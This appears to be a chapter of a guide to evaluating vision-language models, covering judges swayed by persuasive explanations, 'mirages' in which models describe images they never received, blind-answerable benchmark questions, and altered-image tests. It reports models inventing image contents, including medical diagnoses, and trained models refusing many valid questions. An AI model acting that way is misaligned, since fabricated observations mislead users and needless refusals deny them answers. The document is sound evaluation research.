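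Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation, 67.7 per cent with a plain one and 63.5 per cent with a reasoning trace. Its IRR also rose a little, and the generic paragraph changed its c about as much as the explanations did, so what the explanations said seems to have had little effect on it. With a plain explanation, Luna's CRR rose from 28.1 to 38.5 per cent and its IRR fell from 22.6 to 16.7, so it became better at telling wrong answers from right ones. But on a separate set of questions, with 120 wrong answers, a plain explanation lowered its CRR from 75.0 to 70.8 per cent. The difference is only five answers, but it is a reason not to assume that explanations can't mislead Luna.

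The low rates also depend on how Cai and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped any question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended thinking, or that it flagged for a poor image, unclear wording or a wrong reference answer. The remaining questions were still hard for the judges, which ran at their lowest reasoning settings and answered only 52.1 per cent of the main set correctly themselves. Without extended thinking, GPT-5.4 answered 58.9 per cent correctly. A judge allowed more reasoning might therefore do much better, but asking six open judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict made them rate wrong answers higher, even without explanations.

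The other 70 questions are easy and paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84 per cent of these answers when they came without explanations and 77 per cent when they came with persuasive ones. So the CRR of 42.4 per cent doesn't apply to model judges in general. Some of the supposed errors may also be faults in the benchmark, since a majority of human annotators confirmed only 93.2 per cent of the reference answers in a sample of about 60 items.

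### Hiding the explanation

Cai and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding one sentence to the prompts of ten judges. Here are the average results when the judges were also given reasoning traces.

| Added instruction | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.8% | 13.7% |
| Work out your own answer first | 26.8% | 11.2% |
| The explanation may bias you | 24.3% | 10.9% |
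| The explanation may be persuasive | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 22.8% | 10.5% |

Without any explanation, the same ten judges had a CRR of 40.2 per cent, and none of the instructions restored it to that level. The most effective one, asking the judge to be conservative, raised both rates. The d′ calculated from these averages is 0.59 with or without that instruction, so it mostly made the judges stricter about every answer. Its effect also varied a lot between judges. The instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's CRR from 27.1 to 50.0 per cent but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's.

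A simpler remedy is to remove the explanation before the judge sees the answer. Splitting the answer into claims already removes much of it. If the judge needs the full answer for context, the evaluator can keep the sentences that show what a claim refers to and cut the ones that argue for it. This matters most for ordinary chatbot answers, where the explanation and the conclusion are in the same text. When Cai and colleagues combined them in this way, explanations raised six open judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the explanation and conclusion were separate.

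The evaluator should also hide any box that the answering model has drawn. On the separate set of questions, 12 judges rejected 73.0 per cent of wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation and 57.5 per cent when they came with a plain one. Adding a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rejection rate to 50.3 per cent. The box marked that object correctly, even when the object was the wrong answer.

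The judge's own boxes are still useful, and they are easier to verify than written reasons, which another person or model has to check. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to mark errors in generated images, using either boxes or written reasons as feedback. The two kinds of feedback improved the judges about equally, but checking a box took 0.021 milliseconds, compared with 20.2 for a written reason.

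### What these error rates do to a score

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. A judge with JUPE's average rates would reject the following numbers.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 200 | 85 | 59 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 800 | 186 | 101 |
| Total rejected | 271 | 160 |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 31% | 37% |

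Without explanations, the judge rejects 27 per cent of the answers, and most of the rejected ones are right. Adding explanations lowers the rejection rate to 16 per cent. A developer could conclude that the vision-language model now makes 40 per cent fewer errors, although its answers have not changed.

The judge's accuracy would even rise, from 70 to 76 per cent, because most of the answers are right and it would accept more of them. A judge that accepted every answer would be 80 per cent accurate.

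If the evaluator knows the judge's CRR and IRR, it is possible to estimate the true error rate. The judge rejects some of the wrong answers and some of the right ones, so:

rejected share = error rate × CRR + (1 − error rate) × IRR

Solving for the error rate gives:

true error rate = (rejected share − IRR) ÷ (CRR − IRR)

Without explanations, this is (0.271 − 0.233) ÷ (0.424 − 0.233), or 0.20. With plain explanations, it is (0.160 − 0.126) ÷ (0.297 − 0.126), which is also 0.20.

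The correction fails if the rates come from a different situation. An evaluator who measured them without explanations and applied them to answers with explanations would get an error rate of (0.160 − 0.233) ÷ 0.191, or minus 38 per cent. A negative error rate is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch could give a wrong number that looks believable. The rates can also change with the difficulty of the questions or the model that wrote the answers, as the GPT and Gemini results suggest.

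The formula also becomes unreliable when CRR and IRR are close, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the rejected share contains no information about the error rate. JUPE's average gap of 19 points is already small enough to cause problems. If the evaluator measured the IRR as 27.3 per cent instead of 23.3, the estimate in the first example would fall from 20 per cent to about minus 1. An error that size is quite likely if the IRR comes from fewer than a hundred right answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose gap is 52 points, the same four-point error would change the estimate from 20 per cent to 13.

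Even a perfect correction gives only the overall error rate. It can't show which of the 271 rejected answers are wrong.

### Looking before reading

Another way to improve a judge is to have it describe the image before it considers the answer. Kumar and colleagues designed their MJ1 judge to do this when comparing two responses to the same request. It describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks those claims against its description, assesses each response against a set of criteria, and then scores each one. They argue, citing earlier work, that a model pays less attention to an image as it writes more text, so it should describe the image first.

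The first test of this order used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B without further training, on 500 comparisons for each of two tasks. For edited images, the model picked the better response 66.2 per cent of the time, up from 62.4 per cent with an open-ended prompt. For questions that require reasoning about images, its accuracy rose from 53.4 to 55.1 per cent. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and a gain of 1.7 points on 500 comparisons could easily be chance.

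After training, MJ1 reached 77.0 per cent across four tasks, compared with 58.5 for the original model and 76.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The order of the steps can't account for all of the improvement, because the training also used examples of good judgements and rewarded correct choices. It rewarded the model, too, for keeping its preference when the two responses swapped places, because early in training it had chosen the first response about twice as often as the second.

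When Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model blank images or images from other examples, its accuracy fell to nearly chance, so its judgements did depend on the images. They admit that a model could still learn to write consistent observations and verdicts without relying on the image, though they think this would be difficult.

Their prompt also contains the responses, so the judge can read the claims before it describes anything. An evaluator can prevent this by sending two separate requests, the first with only the image and the question, and the second with the claim added. But a description written without the claim may leave out the detail that matters, such as the bicycle, so the second request should include the image again.

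### Comparing an answer with a written truth

Some model judges don't need the image because they compare the tested model's answer with a correct answer that someone has already written. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026), a study of how misleading text affects a model's answers, used GPT-4o-mini this way. In one example, the question is what sweetens a cup of coffee. The image shows salt, but the tested model answers "sugar". The judge is given the correct answer, "salt", and only has to recognize that the two words differ in meaning.

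One author audited 719 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 718. The exception was an ambiguous case with a blank answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024, and nothing in JUPE suggests that such a model could get 99.9 per cent of verdicts right by looking at images. It reached that accuracy here because the hard part, working out what the image shows, was already done.

When a judge compares answers with a written truth, whoever writes that truth still has to look at the image. In Lai and Huang's study, Gemini 3 Flash wrote it, and they acknowledge that nobody independently checked it. If the written truth is "sugar" but the image shows salt, the judge will reject the correct answer, and an auditor who compares the judge's verdict with the written truth will agree with the judge.

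The audit may also have been generous, because the auditor saw the judge's verdict before deciding. When Lai and Huang gave the judge less information about each case in another check, its verdicts matched the originals in only 90.2 per cent of 1,799 cases. The extra information may have helped the original judge, but the auditor may also have accepted some debatable verdicts.

A written reference answer works well when each question has one short answer that a person has checked against the image. It is harder to use for a full description, because someone would have to write down everything a model might reasonably mention.

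### Validating a judge

An evaluator can find out how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with those of people who have looked at the images.

1. Draw a random sample of claims from the answers to be scored, with a separate sample for each model. Use the same image size, prompt and format as in the full evaluation. A judge's results on JUPE or any other benchmark are no substitute for this.

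2. Have people label the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Set aside claims that the image can't settle and record what the judge does with them. If a judge can only accept or reject, its verdicts on those claims would distort both rates.

3. Use part of the sample to improve the judge's prompt, and measure CRR and IRR on the rest. Otherwise the prompt may suit those particular claims and do worse on new ones. Keep all claims about one image in the same part.

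4. Check that the sample includes enough wrong claims. If 10 per cent of claims are wrong, a sample of 500 contains only about 50 of them. A measured CRR of 80 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and somewhat more if many of the claims come from the same images.

5. Calculate the rates separately for each type of claim, because an average can hide a weakness such as poor counting.

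6. Run the judge again with the explanations added or removed, and once more with blank images. If explanations change its verdicts, leave them out of the full evaluation. If blank images hardly change the gap between CRR and IRR, the judge is not getting much from the images.

7. Use people's labels to estimate the error rate directly. Suppose the judge rejects 27 per cent of claims, and people find that 31 of 100 randomly chosen rejected claims are wrong, along with 32 of 200 accepted ones. The estimated error rate is 0.27 × 0.31 + 0.73 × 0.16, or 20 per cent, with a margin of about 4 points. This avoids dividing by the small gap between CRR and IRR. Labelling 300 random claims and ignoring the judge would give almost the same margin, so a judge this weak adds very little to the estimate.

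8. Repeat the validation whenever the judge, its prompt or the model under test changes. A commercial service may update a model without changing its name, so it is worth keeping a few hundred labelled claims and rerunning the judge on them before each evaluation.

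## Withholding the image to see whether the answer depended on it

A judge may correctly accept a claim that was only a guess, such as calling a bus red because many buses are. The simplest test is to ask "What colour is the bus?" again without the photograph. If the model still answers "red", it didn't need the photograph to answer correctly.

A model can also answer correctly without the image if the question contains clues. A model asked "What animal is on the poster?" can infer that the poster shows an animal and guess a dog, which is a likely answer. In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options may be easy to rule out. And if the question comes from a public benchmark, the model's training data may have included the question and its answer.

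### Ways to withhold an image

The test has several versions, and each has its own complications.

| What the model receives | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| The question with no image | Some chat apps may warn the model that nothing is attached |
| A blank image | "The image is black" is a correct description |
| Random noise | The model may describe the noise, which is also correct |
| An unrelated image of a different kind, such as an invoice | The mismatch is easy to notice |
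| An unrelated image of the same kind, such as another street | It may also contain a red bus |
| No image, and an instruction to guess | Answering is no longer a fault, so only accuracy matters |

Responses to unrelated images of the same kind are the hardest to judge. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) had two people label a model's responses to questions paired with unsuitable images. The two disagreed on 46 of 140 responses when the image was unrelated but of the same kind, and on 13 of 140 when it was blank.

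The evaluator should record separately whether the model points out that the image is missing or wrong, and whether its answer matches the correct answer for the original image. If the correct answer is "red", a model that guesses "red" without mentioning the missing photograph fails the first check and passes the second.

### Describing an image that isn't there

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models produce mirages, which are confident descriptions of images the models never received. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, birds and handwriting. Each question asks about an image, but the researchers sent none and didn't mention that it was missing. GPT-5 then read the responses and flagged those that mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses it didn't flag.

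The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

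In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again without attaching anything. Many responses reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common overall. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so this experiment is closest to a failed upload that the software doesn't detect.

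The wording of the prompt strongly affects these rates. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. The companies' own chat apps pointed out missing images more often than their developer services did. Two mirage rates are therefore comparable only if the prompts match.

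The judge is another source of error. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to GPT-4o-mini and compared its labels with human labels for 420 responses. It identified 96 per cent of the mirages, but people agreed with only 48 per cent of its mirage labels. One reason is that this judge is given only the response, so it also counts accurate descriptions of an unrelated image as mirages. That can't happen on Phantom-0, which has no images, so mirage rates there are probably less inflated.

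### What the developers report

In a similar test, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often its models answered anyway. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5, so the low figure needs some explanation. CharXiv covers only charts, while Phantom-0 ranges from birds to floor plans. OpenAI also ran GPT-5 with extended reasoning, whereas Phantom-0's results include models with reasoning turned down or off. The 9 per cent figure therefore does not show that GPT-5 almost always notices a missing image.

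Its successor, GPT-5.2, did worse at first. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it was more likely than earlier models to answer when the images were missing. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, where an instruction to answer directly doubled the mirage rate on unsuitable images from 44.7 to 89.9 per cent.

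If a prompt accepts only an integer, a model can't report a missing image without breaking the instructions, so it seems a little unfair to blame the model entirely for answering with a number. But a business that extracts numbers from invoices might use that kind of prompt. The fairest solution is to test the prompt people will use, and to allow "no image" as an answer if the results are bad.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on questions from ten fields, including medicine, documents and video. It paired each question with the right image, an unrelated image from the same field, one from another field, and a black image. Its mirage rate counts the answers models gave for unsuitable images as a share of all pairs, including those with the right image, so it can't exceed 75 per cent. Multiplying it by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images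 for which a model answered anyway.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that also asks whether the image fits the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | nearly 100% | 79% |

The figures in the first column are probably too high, because the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty. The second column uses the model's own label for the image, so some of the improvement comes from the change in measurement. Still, the stronger models can often recognize an unsuitable image when prompted to check, though they rarely mention the problem unprompted.

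The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that include images, so its results are not evidence about how Astra handles a missing image.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six standard benchmarks, with the images and then without them. The prompts were otherwise the same. They define a mirage score as:

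mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These ratios look worse than they should because they include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of them correctly with the images. Flipping a coin would get 50 per cent without them, for a mirage score of 71 per cent. A fairer measure subtracts chance from both accuracies:

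share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

The version of MMMU-Pro in this study is a set of college-level questions with four options each, so chance accuracy is 25 per cent. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0 per cent of the 1,730 questions correctly with images and 47.9 per cent (829 questions) without them. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images as a share of the accuracy with them, is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63 per cent. Subtracting chance from both accuracies lowers the share to 22.9 ÷ 51.0, or 45 per cent.

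The table gives the same calculation for three models, using the counts that Asadi and colleagues report. Each cell gives the mirage score, then the share kept above chance. Chance is 20 per cent for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, and MicroVQA, which is about microscope images, because each question has five options.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
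| GPT-5.1 | 63%, 45% | 67%, 52% | 71%, 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73%, 57% | 75%, 64% | 71%, 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55%, 35% | 49%, 31% | 47%, 25% |

Even the corrected figures are high for questions that are supposed to test vision. But they don't support one of the study's strongest claims, that the models' accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy the images added. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32.1 per cent of the MicroVQA questions without images and 68.8 per cent with them, so the images added 36.7 points. Images also accounted for slightly more than half of its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM. The figures may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

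Models may answer some questions correctly without images because they are familiar with the benchmarks. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's no-image accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name contains no information about biology or medicine, so it probably helps the model recall the style of the questions or the questions themselves.

To see how well a model could score using only such patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained one that can't process images. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a text model with 3 billion parameters that is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a private set of test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

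The comparison with radiologists is less dramatic than it sounds, because the text model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably hadn't practised on them. If the correct option tended to be longer than the others, for example, the model could learn to pick the longest one. Its score is strong evidence that many of the answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions, but it gives no reason to think the model could help a patient.

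### Asking the model to guess

To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark builders often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this method with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, asking it to guess lowered its accuracy in 23, raised it in 5 and made no difference in 2.

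They suggest that when a model behaves as if there is an image, it may draw on patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it reasons openly about the most likely answer. This is possible, but they tested only one model, and the instruction to guess also told it to write down its reason. That request alone might have changed some answers.

Whatever the explanation, a benchmark builder who removes only the questions a model can answer when told to guess will leave in others it can answer without the image.

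### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

B-Clean is the method that Asadi and colleagues propose for repairing a benchmark. It has four steps:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
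4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

They applied it to three models, skipping the third step. The last three columns give accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
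| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Luck alone would remove many of the questions, so this table doesn't show that three quarters of them don't need an image. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that all three miss is (3/4)³, or 42 per cent, so they would remove 58 per cent of MMMU-Pro, about 1,000 questions. The real models removed 75 per cent. With five options, guessing would remove 49 per cent, compared with the 74 and 77 per cent that the models removed.

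The three models weren't just guessing, because they often answered the same questions correctly without the image, as one would expect if those questions are easy to answer from the text. If each model had kept its no-image accuracy on MMMU-Pro but its correct answers had been unrelated to the others', filtering with all three would have removed about 85 per cent of the questions, which is more than it did.

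Lucky guesses remove more questions as more models are compared. Ten models guessing at random among four options would remove 94 per cent of the questions. An evaluator could limit this by running the no-image test three times, with the options in a different order each time, and removing a question only if the same model gets it right every time. A model that guesses at random would do that on 1 question in 64. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of school maths problems with figures, gives each model three attempts at every problem with the figure and three without, so it would allow this kind of check.

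The scores after cleaning are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, which is below chance. This can happen because the cleaning removed every question the model had answered correctly without the image. A model that ignored the image and always repeated its earlier answer would score zero on the remaining questions. So the fall doesn't measure how much of the original score came from guessing. Questions with a wrong answer key are also likely to remain, since a model that knows the subject won't choose the answer marked correct.

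The cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, but the margins were so small that either change could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro by about 5 questions out of 428, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM by about 10 out of 514.

Asadi and colleagues accept several of these limits. They say that B-Clean may miss some questions, that its scores aren't absolute measures, and that nobody should compare them with scores for models outside the cleaning process. They also don't claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. Reporting accuracy with and without images side by side, which is close to another of their suggestions, avoids most of these problems and keeps the whole benchmark.

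### The same answer with and without the image

If a model says a bus is red both with and without the photograph, it may have ignored the photograph, or it may have used it and reached the same answer. *Mirage Probes* tries to distinguish these cases using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

The researchers first needed examples of both kinds of response. They labeled a response to an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image, and as non-mirage if the model, shown no image, replied that it couldn't tell. They left out other cases as ambiguous. They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. Sometimes the new wording changed the label, which gave them two responses about the same image with opposite labels.

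They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of two open models to tell the two kinds apart. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. One type of probe was right 72 to 75 per cent of the time on VQA-RAD and 57 to 68 per cent on MMMU-Pro and a medical benchmark. A probe that used the difference between two matched responses was right 71 to 97 per cent of the time, but an evaluator couldn't apply it to a single answer.

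The researchers hypothesize that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text and doesn't represent an image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of things that aren't there and answers as if it had been shown them. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would help only with the first. The hypothesis rests on labels that can be wrong. For example, the answer "red" gets the mirage-like label even when the model used the image of the bus, if it would have given the same answer without the image.

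### Catching an unsuitable image before answering

Software can also check whether an image fits the question before the user sees an answer. Miah and colleagues built a check of this kind using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors so that matching pairs end up close together. Their method, TC-LIA, compares the question with each patch of the image at every layer of CLIP's image encoder. For a suitable image, the best-matching patches tend to become more similar to the question in the later layers. The score is a weighted sum:

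score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer similarity + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The gain is the average similarity in the later layers minus the average in the earlier ones, and the slope is the overall trend. If the score is too low, the system refuses to answer.

TC-LIA correctly classified 83.5 per cent of the pairs as related, unrelated or blank, and let through 10 per cent of the unsuitable images. Adding other signals, including the model's own assessment of the image, raised accuracy to between 84.5 and 88.4 per cent, depending on the model. The full system took only about 6 per cent longer than the model alone.

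Much of this performance doesn't need the elaborate score, since a classifier that used only the final similarity was right 82.1 per cent of the time. The score also did no better than chance when the question was about one chest X-ray and the image was another, which is where a mistake could matter most. The method could probably stop a system from diagnosing an unrelated photograph, but it wouldn't detect an X-ray from the wrong patient.

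The check only estimates whether the image is relevant to the question. It can't show that the answer is correct or that the model used the image.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages mirages. Training rewards a model for predicting the right answer, and a model that ignores the image can do this well if the question makes the answer predictable. They state the best possible result for such a model as a formula:

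extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The loss is the training penalty for poor predictions, and H measures uncertainty about the answer, A. The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the question, Q, and the second is what remains after also seeing the image, V. A model gains less from the image when the answer is easier to predict from the question alone. Suppose 90 per cent of the buses in the training data are red, the rest are blue, and the image always shows the colour clearly. Ignoring the image then adds 0.47 bits to the loss per question. If half the buses were blue, it would add 1 bit.

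Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues add such questions in a training method called TIDE. The first stage trains the model to match questions with the right images. The second shows it each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field, and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer only when it has the right image and to decline otherwise.

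The test covered ten open models, some of them trained more than once. When given an unsuitable image, the models answered as if it were suitable 45 to 88 per cent of the time before training and 3 to 18 per cent afterwards. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on blank images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
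| Mirages on wrong images from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declined to answer about the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows how often the model declined to answer even when it had the right image. The rate ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent in individual runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined too often. One run with another model, InternVL3-8B, cut mirages to 2.9 per cent but refused to answer questions on 44.3 per cent of the right images, which is too many for the model to be much use.

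A simpler method, a filter based on image–question similarity, prevented mirages about as well as the trained model. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both allowed mirages on 6.0 per cent of unsuitable images. The filter rejected slightly fewer of the right images, but the trained model answered 45.4 per cent of questions about them correctly, compared with 38.4 per cent with the filter and 55.2 per cent with neither.

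Training only on questions with the right image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7 to 96.4 per cent, so ordinary extra training can make the problem much worse. Adding blank images to the training set eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still produced them for 91.6 per cent of wrong images, so a test that used only blank images would have missed the problem.

Training a model to decline also limits what the no-image test can reveal. If a model always declines when there is no image, its no-image accuracy is zero, and B-Clean would remove no questions because of that model. The same model could still answer "red" whenever it receives a photograph of a bus, without checking the colour. To detect this, the evaluator has to keep the photograph and edit the bus to make it green.

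## Altering the image, or the text beside it

In the *altered-image test*, the evaluator changes only the colour of the bus in the photograph, from red to green, and asks "What colour is the bus?" about both versions. The model gets credit only if it answers "red" for the original and "green" for the edited copy.

The edit should change one easily visible fact that the model would otherwise expect. For example, changing the last letter of BAKERY would work, because a model that guesses the word from its first few letters would still write BAKERY. Moving the bench slightly to the left would be a poor test because nobody expects it to be in one exact spot.

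### Why both answers have to be right

Suppose an evaluator has 100 photographs and an edited copy of each, and asks the same yes/no question, such as "Is the bus red?", about both images in each pair. Each edit reverses the correct answer.

| How the model answers | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the expected answer | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
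| Uses the image for 60 pairs and gives the expected answer for the other 40 | 80% | 60% |

A model that ignores every edit still gets half marks when each question is scored separately. If only the edited copies are scored, a model could get full marks by learning that test images are strange and always picking the strange answer. Its pair score would be zero because it would answer wrongly on every unedited image.

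Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, *HallusionBench*. It has 1,129 yes/no questions, of which 447 come with an original image, 504 with an edited one and 178 with no image. They swapped Delaware and Arizona on one map, and GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested, still answered as if Delaware were in its usual place.

| | Single questions right | Right on every version of a question |
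|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 67.6% | 31.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.1% | 9.5% |
| Random guessing | 46.0% | 15.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better than guessing on single questions but worse than guessing on whole sets. It tended to answer yes, which is wrong for one of the two versions when the edit reverses the answer.

These models are long out of date, but one problem with the design still matters. When a model was right about the original and gave the same answer about the edited copy, Guan and colleagues attributed the mistake to prior knowledge. But a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that got the edited copy wrong because it couldn't make out the edit would also repeat its first answer. Under their rule, that mistake would be attributed to prior knowledge too.

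### Typical errors and random errors

A question with many possible answers gives more information, because different wrong answers can point to different errors. If a photograph shows a dog with five legs and the model answers "four", it has made a *typical* error, giving the answer that would be right for almost any other dog. If it answers "six", it probably miscounted.

Errors that come from a model's learned expectations are harder to catch without altering the image or the text. They tend to recur when the evaluator repeats the question, so taking the most common of several answers doesn't remove them. A model judge with the same expectations may also approve them. Random errors vary more, so repeating the question is more likely to reveal them.

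The altered-image test isolates cases where a model reports what is usual, such as the typical number, colour, position or wording, instead of what the image shows. It won't catch omissions, or invented details where the model has no default answer.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, measured how often models report what is typical instead of what the image shows, mainly by changing familiar counts. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed the number of stars or stripes on flags and of rows or columns on game boards. Five models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. They counted the altered animals' legs correctly 2.1 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy across seven kinds of task was 17.1 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of their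 answers were the wrong answer that the familiar version would suggest.

That average is slightly high because one of the seven tasks, on optical illusions, counts both original and altered versions, while the other six count only altered ones. The models scored 50.9 per cent on the illusion task overall but only 23.7 per cent on the altered versions, which implies about 78 per cent on the originals. They mostly gave the textbook answer to both, rather than guessing at random as the combined score might suggest. If the illusion task counted only altered versions, the overall average would be about 13 per cent.

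Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from the altered images, so that there was less to remind the model of the familiar subject.

| | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Expected wrong answer | 75.7% | 35.1% |
| Other wrong answer | about 7% | about 27% |

The models gave the expected answer much less often, but about half of the answers that replaced it were wrong too. The models were also bad at counting, which their tendency to give the expected answer had partly hidden. Two models trained specially to count did better on the altered images, averaging 36.0 per cent. Telling the original five to double-check their answers or rely only on the image helped very little.

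### FREAK

*FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method well beyond counting. Its benchmark has 1,799 questions about 1,786 realistic images, each with one detail that contradicts common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom and green at the top.

Image generators also make the error of drawing what is typical. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi logo with five rings, it often drew the usual four. Yin and colleagues therefore made their images in stages. A language model proposed an object, one of its true details and a false replacement for that detail. An image generator drew the normal object, and an editing model then changed the detail. People checked the questions and discarded images that looked unrealistic or didn't show the change clearly.

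Of these questions, 1,000 are multiple choice. The options are the correct answer, the expected answer, another wrong answer and "The correct answer is not listed". The model answers the other 799 in its own words, and GPT-5-mini classifies each response as correct, "Commonsense Error" or "Other Error". These classifications matched human ones about 91 per cent of the time.

A hundred undergraduates provided the human baseline. Each answered about 18 questions, too few to get used to the trick. The students knew that some images might be counterintuitive, and the models' prompt contained a similar warning.

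| | Correct | Expected wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 86.7% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 40.3% | 14.3% |
| o3 | 43.0% | 43.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 44.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.9% | 55.6% | 14.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models tested. The last column is almost the same for all four models, so they differ almost entirely in their typical errors. Counting questions are an exception. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected wrong answer 41.3 per cent of the time and another wrong answer 34.7 per cent of the time, which again suggests two separate weaknesses.

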